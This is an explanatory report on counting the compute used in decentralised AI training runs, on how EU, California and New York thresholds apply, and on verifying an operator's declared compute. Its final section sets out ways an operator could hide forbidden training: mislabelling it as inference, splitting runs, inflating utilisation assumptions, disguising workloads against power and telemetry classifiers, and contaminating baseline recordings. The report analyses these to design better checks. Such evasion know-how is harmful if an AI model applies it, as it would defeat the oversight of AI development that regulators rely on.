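The hardware figures are at least plausible. The project set aside 20 minutes per round for training and expected each participant to have at least eight B200 chips. Processing 11.8 million tokens in that time takes about 5.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip, a little over half the peak speed of an H100, which is older and slower than the B200.

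### Updates that never reached the model

The last row of the table includes updates that the validator didn't select, which were about 31% of those submitted. If every sender had done the full 30 steps, compute performed would be 44% higher than compute used.

That percentage could be too high, because the validator rejected some updates on suspicion of copying, and copying an update takes hardly any compute. It could also be too low, because the count of submitted updates leaves out participants who dropped out partway through a round without sending one. The count also excludes the validator's own work of running the model on small batches of data before and after applying an update.

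Some of the waste was deliberate, because the team aimed to have slightly more active participants than places so that someone could immediately replace a participant who left. But the limit of 20 can't explain all the unselected updates, since an average of three places per round stayed empty.

Even an accepted update contained only part of what the participant had computed. SparseLoCo sends only the 64 largest changes in each block of 4,096 and saves the rest for later rounds, reducing them by 5% each time. If the participant leaves, the saved changes never reach the model. Working out which operations produced them would be impractical, so the simplest rule is to count all the training behind an accepted update as compute used, and to publish the rule with the total.

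Avraham and colleagues report training an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens in Pluralis's 2026 run, which gives 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP. Their figure for compute performed is 19% higher, and the warm-up steps of newly joined machines explain little of the gap. The rest might be recomputation, lost work or a more detailed formula. The total needs an explanation because these possibilities would have different implications for how much compute was used.

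### When contributors generate the training data

Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-2 by training an existing 32-billion-parameter model, QwQ-32B, with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and learns from the answers that earn a reward. Contributors' machines generated the answers. A central cluster that Prime Intellect trusted used them to update the parameters and sent out the new version.

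In each round, the cluster needed 16 answers to each of 256 mathematics or coding problems. If all 16 answers to a problem were right, or all were wrong, the model could learn nothing from comparing them, so the system discarded them and collected more.

Generating a token needs only the forward pass, so it takes about 2N operations instead of 6N. The basic count is therefore:

C = 2N × tokens generated + 6N × tokens used for training

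*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) reports that generation took on average 4.5 times as many operations as training, although it rounds this to four elsewhere. At 4.5, the contributors' machines, which did the generation, accounted for 82% of the compute. Applying 6ND only to the tokens in the training batches would miss that share.

If the team counted operations by the same rules, the ratio also means contributors generated about 13 or 14 tokens for each token the cluster trained on. That number could be higher if the team's training figure includes recomputation, which the cluster used.

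Multiplying the contributors' GPU-hours by the utilisation of a training cluster would cause the opposite error, overstating their share of the compute. Epoch AI points out that memory speed limits how fast a model generates text, so generation takes more GPU-hours than its number of operations would suggest.

This run produced at least two kinds of unused work. The first was files that failed the checks. They never reached the cluster, and the system expelled the machines that sent them. The second was answers in the discarded groups. These could be valid, but the system had to generate them to find out that the model would learn nothing from them. Both kinds count as compute performed. Neither supplied data for an update, so on a strict definition neither counts as compute used, although the second kind was a normal part of training the model.

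Jaghouar and colleagues give the ratio but no total number of operations. An outsider would need the number of tokens in the training batches to calculate a total, and it would cover only the additional training, not the compute already used to train QwQ-32B.

### How large these runs have become

At the end of December 2025, Epoch AI, which had reviewed more than 100 papers on decentralised training, estimated that the largest pre-training runs over the internet had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP. This was about 1,000 times less compute than was used for the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. It also estimated that the compute used by the largest decentralised projects had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier training compute had recently grown fivefold a year. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about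 five and a half years.

Epoch doubted that this would happen, mainly because it expected the projects to struggle to find enough hardware. It compared them with two existing networks. The volunteer project Folding@home reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s at its peak, enough for about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Bitcoin's infrastructure is worth about $30 billion, and Epoch estimated that the same money spent on AI chips would support a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Each comparison assumes that people would offer AI hardware on a similar scale, but the owners of Bitcoin's hardware had a strong financial reason to buy it.

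Epoch's estimate of 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s for the effective speed of the network that was training Covenant-72B looks too high. At that speed, the training run's 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP would take about six days. The paper's settings imply about 91 days, because each of the 6,190 rounds took 20 minutes of training and an average of 70 seconds of communication. The network's useful speed was probably closer to 7 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which would make it about 4,000 times slower than a frontier data centre, rather than 300 times slower as Epoch estimated.

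Growth since then seems to have been slower than Epoch's trend. From INTELLECT-1 in November 2024 to the announcement of Covenant-72B in March 2026, the record rose eightfold, or about fivefold a year. Epoch estimates the same rate for frontier models, so the gap would not be closing. Two runs are weak evidence for a trend, and the top of Epoch's range is higher than the 6ND figure for Covenant-72B. A higher starting point would make recent growth look even slower.

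Several later projects claim to be larger, but usually by number of parameters. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes an "early pretraining run" of a 100-billion-parameter model, which reached about 30% utilisation on A100s. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* calls it the largest decentralised run ever announced and reports that it used 48 A100s in five US data centres, although Cruz calls the hardware "globally distributed". At 30% utilisation, 48 A100s perform about 4.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so they would need more than three years to match Covenant-72B's compute.

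The company 0G promotes DiLoCoX, a 107-billion-parameter system, as a general training framework and contrasts it with Covenant-72B's single completed run. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reports plans to train a much larger model on the network that trained Covenant-72B. As of early October 2026, Covenant-72B still appears to be the largest completed run with a published token count.

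| Run | Who supplied the hardware | Total from published figures |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 30 companies and individuals | 6 × 10^22 FLOP |
| INTELLECT-2 | Contributors for generation, a central cluster for training | Ratio only: 4.5 to 1 |
| Consilience | Approved participants | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Covenant-72B | Anyone with fast enough chips | 4.8 to 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Pluralis's 2026 run | Pluralis and 330 outside machines | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 3.08 × 10^22 performed |
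| Orion-100B | 48 A100s in five data centres | None without a token count |

### What an outsider can see

INTELLECT-2 had a central orchestrator, which assigned tasks to machines, and a shared ledger. When a contributor installed the software, it detected the machine's GPU, memory and storage, and sent these details with the machine's internet address to a separate directory that only authorised parts of the system could read. The orchestrator collected signals, logs and performance figures from each machine. The ledger recorded who owned the run and what each contributor had supplied, using cryptographic addresses instead of names.

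Prime Intellect could match contributions to the chips the machines reported. Someone reading only the ledger could count contributions but couldn't convert them to GPU-hours. The ledger wasn't a complete history of the machines either, since the system removed those that stopped responding.

Covenant-72B's public record has similar gaps. The Covenant team counted at least 70 participant IDs on the blockchain and treats this as a lower limit on the number of participants, because an ID can change hands. But one owner might also hold several IDs, which would make the true number smaller. Clark's newsletter *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes about 20 participants with eight B200s each, or roughly 160 chips at a time. That estimate depends on the team's description of the hardware, because an accepted update looks the same on the blockchain whether it came from eight B200s or a larger number of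 older chips.

An outsider can still make a reasonable model-side estimate by multiplying the number of accepted updates by the tokens used for each one and by 6N. This works for Covenant-72B because the rules fixed the amount of training per update. Under Decoupled DiLoCo, two accepted updates may involve very different amounts of training, so the outsider would also need each learner's token count, which is sent only to the syncer.

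A central operator can keep all of this private, whereas nobody can easily withdraw a blockchain entry after the run. But the operator is more likely than a blockchain to have records of the rejected updates, the hours and the chip models. For Covenant-72B, the published settings imply about 430,000 B200-hours across all active participants. If participants rented those chips, cloud companies have bills for the hours, but the blockchain doesn't link those bills to participant IDs.

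## What the law counts, and who must report it

Gaps in the records become a legal problem when a run approaches a compute threshold. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set one at 10^26. The models trained over the internet so far used far less. Covenant-72B, for example, used about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth of the EU threshold. But a consortium that combined volunteers' machines with large cloud and grant allocations could pass the EU threshold, and it would have to decide which of its operations count.

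### The EU's cumulative total

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The model's provider, roughly the party that develops it and puts it on the EU market, must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026.

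A recital of the Act lists pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning among the activities to count. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give more detail. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The general rule is to count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This differs from both compute performed and compute used. If a developer generates 100 samples of text and trains on the best ten, the operations for all 100 count, because the developer needed them all to make the selection. Compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data is an exception and does not count.

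Later training stages also count. The Commission treats everything the provider does to a model after the start of the large pre-training run as work on the same model, including changes made after release. If the developer merged several models or started from an existing one, the compute used to produce the original parameters also counts toward the total.

Developers may leave out safety tests, the training of reward models, and the training of a larger model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one. They may also leave out recomputation. On this point the Commission agreed with the Frontier Model Forum rather than with Casper and colleagues.

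Discarded runs are harder to classify. Developers need not count exploratory experiments that improved the model only through what people learned from them, or failed experiments in generating data. The guidelines don't mention training steps lost when a machine disappears, or the second copy of a volunteer's job that a project runs as a check. This work doesn't change the final parameters, which suggests leaving it out. But one could argue that the check was as necessary to the result as the 90 rejected samples, so a careful developer would record such work separately and explain the decision to count or exclude it.

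The guidelines also use 10^23 FLOP as an indication that a model is general-purpose, provided it can generate language, or images or video from text. For models without systemic risk, they use a second, narrower definition that counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". The difference between the two definitions could be large for a model like INTELLECT-2, where generating answers took 82% of the compute. If those answers count as private synthetic data, the cumulative total includes all the compute used to generate them, even the discarded ones. Whether that compute contributed "directly" to parameter updates is debatable.

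### Accepted methods and errors

Providers can use the hardware-side count, the model-side count or any other method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They must document their assumptions and count every operation equally, whatever its precision.

The European Commission's hardware formula can give the wrong total when a run mixes chips that work for different lengths of time. It uses an average peak speed, weighted by the number of chips of each type, and assumes that all the chips run for the whole period. Suppose the university group in the opening example rents its 32 H100s for 240 hours each, and 200 volunteers each run an RTX 4090 for 20 hours. The average peak is about 279 trillion FLOP/s. Multiplying this by all 11,680 chip-hours gives a total about 60% too low, even if every chip has the same utilisation, because the volunteers'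 cards make up 86% of the chips but supply only about a third of the hours.

The Commission handles changes in the number of chips by dividing the run into periods in which the number stays constant. Volunteers join and leave so often that a run could have thousands of these periods. Calculating compute separately for each type of chip is easier, and it is allowed because the choice of method is free.

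With a 30% margin, a provider that estimates 9 × 10^24 FLOP may have used up to 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold. The guidelines require a provider whose estimate is below the threshold to keep monitoring its compute, but they don't require it to notify the Commission just because the margin extends above 10^25. The whole margin fits under the threshold only if the estimate is below about 7.7 × 10^24. A provider still can't pick the lowest defensible number, because the estimate has to reflect its best judgement.

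### Changing somebody else's model

A different test applies when one organisation modifies another's model. The European Commission generally considers the modifier a new provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other model.

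This seems to leave a gap in which a model can cross the threshold without anyone having to notify the Commission. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10^24, bringing the total to 1.05 × 10^25, above the threshold. The second company added only 31% of the original compute, so it is not normally a provider, and the first company isn't responsible for changes that someone else made on its own account. However, the one-third test is only indicative, and the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds.

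### California and New York

*California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA's database of AI legislation, defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition. California's law has applied since January 2026. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

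Both totals include the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications the developer applies". The duties apply to the frontier developer, meaning the person who trained the model or started training it and who has used or intends to use that much computing power.

These definitions are hard to apply to someone who modifies another developer's model. If a company uses 10^24 FLOP to fine-tune an open model that took 2 × 10^26 to train, the model is over the threshold, but the company used only half a per cent as much compute as the original training run. The more natural reading is that the company isn't a frontier developer, but the opposite reading is possible because the definition of the developer refers back to a total that includes the original run. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements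 for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, license, host or build applications on others' models are not frontier developers, which doesn't settle the case of fine-tuning.

Neither law gives a counting method or an error margin, and neither mentions synthetic data, recomputation or failed runs. These omissions could determine whether a model is covered. For example, a run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP by the 6ND formula comes to 1.07 × 10^26 FLOP if the chips recalculated all their intermediate results and those operations count.

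California and New York law also give a developer less reason to publish its total training compute than EU law does. A notification to the European Commission must state the compute to two significant figures and describe the method. The transparency reports required by the two states cover details such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, but not its training compute. Developers still need a figure to know whether the state laws apply to them. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises them to record their computing assumptions in a memorandum.

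All frontier developers must publish a basic transparency report. They must also report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, are large frontier developers and have further duties, such as publishing a safety framework. In New York they must also register with the state. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the registration portal opened on 10 November 2026 and that the deadline is 1 January 2027. The New York office that runs the scheme decides what information the registration form must contain, so it could eventually require developers to report compute.

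California may make its definition easier to check. Its Department of Technology must recommend any changes by 1 January 2027 and every year after. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify this.

### A consortium with three kinds of hardware

Suppose several universities and a non-profit organisation form a consortium to train a language model. They rent cloud chips, receive a public grant of supercomputer time and recruit volunteers. Their records show the following:

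| Work | FLOP | EU guidelines | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on rented cloud chips | 6.0 × 10^24 | Counts | Counts |
| Training on granted hardware | 2.6 × 10^24 | Counts | Counts |
| Training on volunteers' machines | 1.2 × 10^24 | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data, including rejected text | 0.8 × 10^24 | Counts | Not stated |
| Small experiments to choose settings | 0.6 × 10^24 | Need not count | Not stated |
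| Safety tests | 0.1 × 10^24 | Need not count | Not stated |
| Lost training steps and duplicate volunteer jobs | 0.4 × 10^24 | Not stated | Not stated |
| All compute performed | 11.7 × 10^24 | | |

For the EU, the total is 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP, which the consortium would report as 1.1 × 10^25. Adding the lost and duplicate work would give the same rounded figure. Without the volunteers' compute, the total would be 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP and the presumption would not apply.

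The donated compute should count under all three laws, because the thresholds are set in operations and have no exemption for hardware that the developer didn't own or pay for. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that an earlier version of New York's law also required compute costs of more than $100 million. Under that version, the result could have depended on what cost was assigned to volunteers' free GPU-hours. The final version dropped the cost requirement.

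Small errors in the volunteers' share can matter here. If the volunteers did only half the work in the table, the total would be 1.00 × 10^25, and the model would no longer be above the threshold. This would happen even though the consortium's figure was only 6% too high, far inside the Commission's margin.

Relying on volunteers also makes it harder to know when to notify the Commission. The provider has to do so within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that the model will pass it, and it may learn this before training starts. The Act assumes that developers know early because they allocate their compute in advance. That is reasonable for cloud bookings and grants, but the consortium can't know in advance how many volunteers will take part. It needs to keep a running total, and should notify as soon as it is clear that the volunteers will contribute more than 0.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

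The American laws don't apply at this size. At ten times the size, training alone would come to 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the threshold, and generating the synthetic data would bring the total to 1.06 × 10^26, above it. Whether the consortium was a frontier developer would then depend on whether generating synthetic data counts, which neither law mentions.

### Who has the duty

In an example close to this case, the European Commission says that if a consortium has a model developed by different people or organisations and places it on the market, the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator. The provider may instead be the consortium itself, and the Commission would decide case by case. The cloud company, the grant body and the volunteers are unlikely to be providers just because they supplied hardware, since a provider also has to place the model on the market under its own name.

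Releasing the model free of charge doesn't exempt its provider from these duties, and neither does an open-source licence if the model poses systemic risk. But placing a model on the market means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", and the guidelines don't explain when a free release by universities meets that condition.

In California and New York, who counts as the frontier developer also affects how many duties apply. If it is the lead university, the university's own revenue may well exceed $500 million, which would make it a large frontier developer. A newly formed consortium that no member controls might have hardly any revenue. New York exempts academic research by accredited colleges and universities in the state, but it has no equivalent exemption for the non-profit, and its law does not address joint projects.

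New York's law covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. Read literally, this might cover a model with only one volunteer in Brooklyn. But sending volunteers copies of the model shouldn't count as deployment, because both states exclude sharing a model with a third party mainly to develop it.

New York has the clearest rule for training runs that no legal entity coordinates. The State Senate's text defines a person to include joint ventures, associations and any "group of persons acting in concert". A group of contributors could therefore be a frontier developer without forming a company, although it is unclear whether people who merely run the same software are acting in concert. California's SB 53 has no such definition. If California looked at each contributor separately, five organisations that each supplied 3 × 10^25 FLOP could train a model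 above the threshold without any of them using 10^26.

The EU's definition of a provider includes any "other body", so an unincorporated collaborative can qualify. A provider is harder to identify if many people train a model and someone uploads it anonymously. The model could exceed the threshold and leave the Commission with no one to contact. This remains hypothetical, because each large training run over the internet so far has had an identifiable team that is the obvious candidate for provider or developer.

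### What cloud providers have to report

Neither state law requires a cloud company to report how much compute a customer has used for training, and the EU places the duty to notify on the model's provider. A cloud company is responsible for the total only if it develops a model itself.

The United States briefly had a broader policy under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order introduced reporting for developers of very large models and for large computing clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the cluster rule as covering capacity above 10^20 operations per second with network connections of 100 gigabits per second. That capacity equals roughly 101,000 H100s at peak 16-bit speed. A network of home computers could not have qualified at any size, because an upload speed of 60 megabits per second is more than 1,600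 times too slow.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, after 15 months. Ansari argues that it showed reporting by cloud providers was workable, which is a generous conclusion to draw from so short a period. Ansari accepts that nobody had tested whether the reports would be accurate and complete if someone tried to evade them.

The order also called for checks on the identity of foreign cloud customers. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule that would have required US cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities and report those training certain large models. The department had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order. The revocation did not automatically end the proposal, which also rested on an executive order from January 2021, but a proposed rule creates no duties. When Ansari discussed customer identification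 in April 2026, the American precedent was still the revoked order rather than a rule in force.

Even a final rule of this kind would not have produced a total for the consortium. It would have covered only foreign customers, and Ansari notes that a cloud company's records don't include privately owned hardware or other providers' machines.

Ansari also describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for providers to count each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. The provider would have to assume a utilisation rate to convert chip-hours to FLOP. 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation and 14 million at 20%. If warnings were set at half the EU threshold, the consortium's provider would issue one, because the cloud share is 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP. If the consortium had rented equally from two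 companies, each would have counted 3.0 × 10^24 and neither would have issued a warning.

The Commission therefore has to start from the consortium's own figure. Ansari found that neither the EU nor the United States had set up an independent technical way to check such figures.

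## Verifying the total when the operator may be dishonest

Every count so far starts with work that somebody has declared. An operator who wants a low total can leave out a training run, and the remaining records may look normal. In compute accounting, the verifier, such as a regulator or a foreign government, instead starts with all the chip time at a site and asks the operator to account for it.

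The operator has to argue that confirmed, permitted work took up so much of the site's chip time that too little is left for a forbidden run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) sets out this argument, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how a verifier could test it. Both reports assume an opponent with a government's resources. A company trying to stay below a legal threshold would probably have fewer ways to cheat.

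### The unverified remainder

The unverified remainder is the part of a site's total capacity that its operator has not shown to have been used for permitted work:

unverified remainder = total capacity − verified permitted use

The verifier can rule out a forbidden run only if the remainder is smaller than the compute that run would need.

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and a site has 1,000 H100s. Over 90 days, at their 16-bit peak, the chips can perform at most:

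1,000 × 90 × 86,400 × (989 × 10^12) ≈ 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP

If the operator accounts for 95% of this, the remainder is about 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP, well below the limit. But the combined remainder of three such sites is nearly 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which exceeds the limit. Each site would pass its own inspection, and low-communication training could let the three sites train one model together.

The more sites there are, the less each can leave unexplained:

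| Identical sites | Combined remainder at 5% | Share each site can leave unverified |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 × 10^23 | 13% |
| 3 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 4.3% |
| 10 | 3.8 × 10^24 | 1.3% |
| 100 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.13% |

Remainders also add up over time, because a run can stop at a checkpoint and continue after the next inspection. If a single site always leaves 5% unexplained, its accumulated remainder passes 10^24 FLOP after about eight months. The verifier therefore has to carry each period's remainder forward.

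These figures cautiously assume that hidden training runs at peak speed. At 40% utilisation, exceeding the limit would take the unexplained hours of seven sites. But 8-bit arithmetic doubles the peak speed, so at full utilisation the hours from two sites would be enough.

Compute is harder to verify when the hardware has many owners, because compute accounting is done by site while a compute threshold applies to a model. A developer that rents chips from three companies can't open their records to inspection, and each company's remainder includes unexplained hours from all its customers. Someone has to add the remainders across owners, using a complete list of sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes mandatory reporting of chip clusters, which would help supply that list.

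Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. They recognise that smaller violations could combine into a large one, and suggest setting stricter limits for each part of the check to leave a buffer. In the three-site example, a limit of a third of 10^24 FLOP per site would keep the total within 10^24 FLOP, but only if there are no other sites.

### Converting confirmed work into chip time

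It is hard to show that a site used 95% of its capacity for permitted work, because an honest operator's chips can run well below their peak speed. Suppose such an operator trains permitted models for 95% of the hours at 40% utilisation. The verifier checks the work and confirms 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is only 38% of peak capacity. Subtracting the confirmed FLOP from peak capacity leaves 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP unexplained.

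One solution from Baker and colleagues is to convert the confirmed operations into the hours that an efficient operator would have needed:

chip-hours accounted for = confirmed operations / (peak operations per hour × best achievable utilisation)

The result depends heavily on the utilisation that the verifier assumes:

| Assumed utilisation | Hours accounted for | Hours unverified |
|---|---|---|
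| 40% | 95% | 5% |
| 50% | 76% | 24% |
| 60% | 63% | 37% |

An honest operator fails if the assumption is too high, but a dishonest one can finish the declared work early if it is too low. Suppose the verifier assumes 40%, but the operator's engineers have secretly reached 50%. The declared work then takes only 76% of the hours, which leaves enough for 9.2 × 10^23 FLOP of hidden training, while the account still shows a remainder of 5%. Baker and colleagues recommend a high assumption, with technical help for honest operators who can't reach it.

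The verifier could also use sensors to estimate how many operations the chips performed, and compare that with the number the declared work required. Recomputation makes a mismatch hard to interpret. In Scher and Thiergart's example, an operator declares 10^25 FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25, and the extra operations could be repeated calculations or a second model. The verifier could limit how much recomputation an operator may claim, but forbidding it altogether would make training much less efficient. Inference doesn't normally involve recomputation, so the method suits inference better than training.

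The verifier could also count the hours in which a chip's power draw or network traffic matched the declared work, which avoids converting operations into hours. However, an operator may be able to fit the declared work into fewer hours while preserving its physical pattern. Baker and colleagues want researchers to find out how feasible that is.

### False declarations

All these methods depend on confirming that the declared work is real. An operator could make several kinds of false statement:

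| False statement | Effect on the account | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Training declared as inference | A forbidden run looks like permitted work | Re-execution, network limits, power patterns |
| One run declared as several | Each part falls below the limit | Proof that each run began with random parameters |
| The same work declared twice | Invented hours cover hidden ones | Search for duplicate and near-duplicate jobs |
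| Code containing calculations the chips never performed | Invented hours cover hidden ones | Inspection of the code |
| Output of a hidden run declared as ordinary data | The compute behind the data disappears | Checks on where the data came from |

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a developer that claims to use 80% of a data centre for inference and 20% for training, but is using the whole facility to train one model. At the example site, with 40% utilisation, the declared training would use 6 × 10^23 FLOP, while the real run would use 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the limit.

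To check declarations, the verifier needs a registry of everything the chips did, including the code and a saved transcript of each training run, as in proof-of-learning. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that replaying parts of the transcript takes little compute but gives statistical rather than cryptographic guarantees.

A dishonest operator is harder to check than a dishonest volunteer because the operator also writes the program. A program presented as training might load parameters calculated earlier instead of calculating them. Baker and colleagues propose requiring the operator to divide the program into standard parts, with separate parts for measuring the model's error, calculating how each parameter should change, and making the changes. The verifier could replace the part that calculates the changes with its own version and see whether the results agree. Baker and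 colleagues think inflated compute is hardest to detect when it comes from unnecessary calculations in the code.

Compute accounting can also make re-execution more reliable. Forging a convincing training record may take a lot of compute, and an operator that has to explain nearly all its chip time has little left over for forging one.

Few operators would let a rival inspect their code and model parameters, so Baker and colleagues propose trusted clusters, small data centres where the verifier supplies and secures the chips while the operator controls what information leaves. Scher and Thiergart call this kind of shared infrastructure "a tall order". Giving inspectors direct access to the code instead requires no new technology, but it puts the operator's secrets at risk.

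Research centres face a further problem because their GPUs also do work unrelated to AI, which a verifier would need to check. A physics simulation can save checkpoints from which a verifier can repeat the computation, and the centre could show non-sensitive code openly or move the work to ordinary processors. But on a platform like the National Research Platform, checking this work could require collecting code and saved states from hundreds of groups unconnected to the model in question.

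### Network limits

Some checks don't require access to code. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a site's chips into pods of, say, 128. The chips in a pod can exchange data quickly, but the pod's outside connection is only fast enough for text entering and leaving a deployed model. Ordinary training across several pods would require a much faster connection. Inspectors could check the cables and install cameras to detect changes.

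Network limits are mainly useful against training that the operator declares as inference. They also avoid the problems of utilisation and recomputation, because the verifier only has to show that the pods couldn't have trained a large model together. At 16-bit peak speed, a pod of 128 H100s could perform about 9.8 × 10^23 FLOP over 90 days, just short of the example's limit.

Low-communication training weakens this argument. Suppose a pod generates 100,000 tokens per second at four bytes each, so its connection must carry 0.4 megabytes per second. At that rate, uploading a 7-billion-parameter model in 16-bit format would take nearly ten hours. With Covenant-72B's compression and two bytes per change, the upload would take about nine minutes, which is shorter than the training time in each round of that run. A bandwidth limit high enough for text output could therefore also allow some decentralised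 training.

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose network taps on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world. The taps would calculate a hash, a short fingerprint, of all the data passing through. An auditor could later demand the original data and examine it in a secure facility. The operator could still run hidden work inside the cluster, but would find it hard to send the results out through a tapped cable. The design is specified but is not yet a working product, and Cankaya and colleagues expect developing a demonstration device to cost roughly as much as a small engineering team for a few months.

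### How much a power meter can rule out

Readings from a power meter outside the chips should put a limit on total compute, because every operation uses energy and the operator's software can't change the readings. But that limit depends on the energy per operation, which the operator can change through the number format, the values in the calculation and the chip's voltage.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, derived a limit on the hidden operations that even a perfect meter can't rule out:

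hidden operations ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × declared operations + spare overhead energy] / r_hidden

Here r_high and r_low are the most and least energy a declared operation might use, and r_hidden is the least a hidden operation might use. Overhead includes cooling and idle power. Suppose a site declares 10^24 operations that could take 1.0 to 1.2 picojoules each, while a hidden operation takes at least 0.5 picojoules. If we ignore overhead, the meter reading is consistent with up to 4 × 10^23 hidden operations. Hidden work must also fit into the time that declared work leaves free, so the final limit is either this energy limit or the number of operations that fit in that time, whichever is smaller.

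Using measurements on A100s, Kimpson and colleagues expressed the limit as a fraction of the machine's capacity in the declared number format. If the same fractions applied to the 1,000 H100s in the example, the results would be:

| Case | Fraction of capacity | Hidden FLOP at one site |
|---|---|---|
| Power meter alone, upper bound | 1.16 | 8.9 × 10^24 |
| Amount hidden by a tested schedule | at least 0.41 | at least 3.2 × 10^24 |
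| Most restricted case | 0.059 | 4.5 × 10^23 |

The highest fraction exceeds 1 because hidden work can use a faster number format. That fraction combines worst-case values that might never occur together, but the tested schedule alone would hide more than three times the example's limit. In the most restricted case, the verifier can re-run the declared work under the operating conditions it observed. It could then use the meter to rule out a forbidden run at one site, but not at three. All these results assume that the declared work took place, which a power meter can't confirm.

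### Recognising training from power and counters

Power readings may be more useful for identifying what kind of work a chip is doing. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded 930 five-second samples of an H200's power draw while it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. A classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. The optimiser's parameter-update step was particularly recognisable.

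Another source of evidence is the data that GPUs already report, such as activity and memory use. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) tested a classifier on data from inference, other programs and 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised as something else. But the operator controls the hardware that produces these readings, and Kimpson and colleagues point out that the tamper-resistant systems needed to trust the readings don't yet exist.

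Both kinds of classifier can fail against unfamiliar disguises. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reports that a telemetry classifier with 98% accuracy detected only 43% of one type of disguised fine-tuning. Gargiulo's method detected 48–88% of a similar type, but adding a test for optimiser updates raised this to at least 98%.

Kimpson tested an approach that Scher and Thiergart had suggested earlier, in which the verifier records the chip doing permitted work and later flags anything different. Kimpson clamped a current probe to one H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, inference and training. The detector learned only from the idling and inference, yet it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows containing training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it found all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically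 within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

These are impressive results for a single chip running a model with only 168 million parameters. However, one false alarm per 8.8 hours on each chip would mean about 2,700 a day at the 1,000-chip site. That rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single alarm, but inspectors would still need a way to handle large numbers of false alarms. Kimpson also didn't test an operator who adjusts the disguise after studying the detector.

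The recordings of permitted work are another weak point. If the verifier forgets to include idling, the alarm sounds almost constantly when the chip is idle, which reveals the mistake. Contaminated recordings are more dangerous. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold, detection of one hidden run fell to zero with no more false alarms than before. Testing the detector on known training doesn't always reveal the contamination, because in this case the detector still detected ordinary training.

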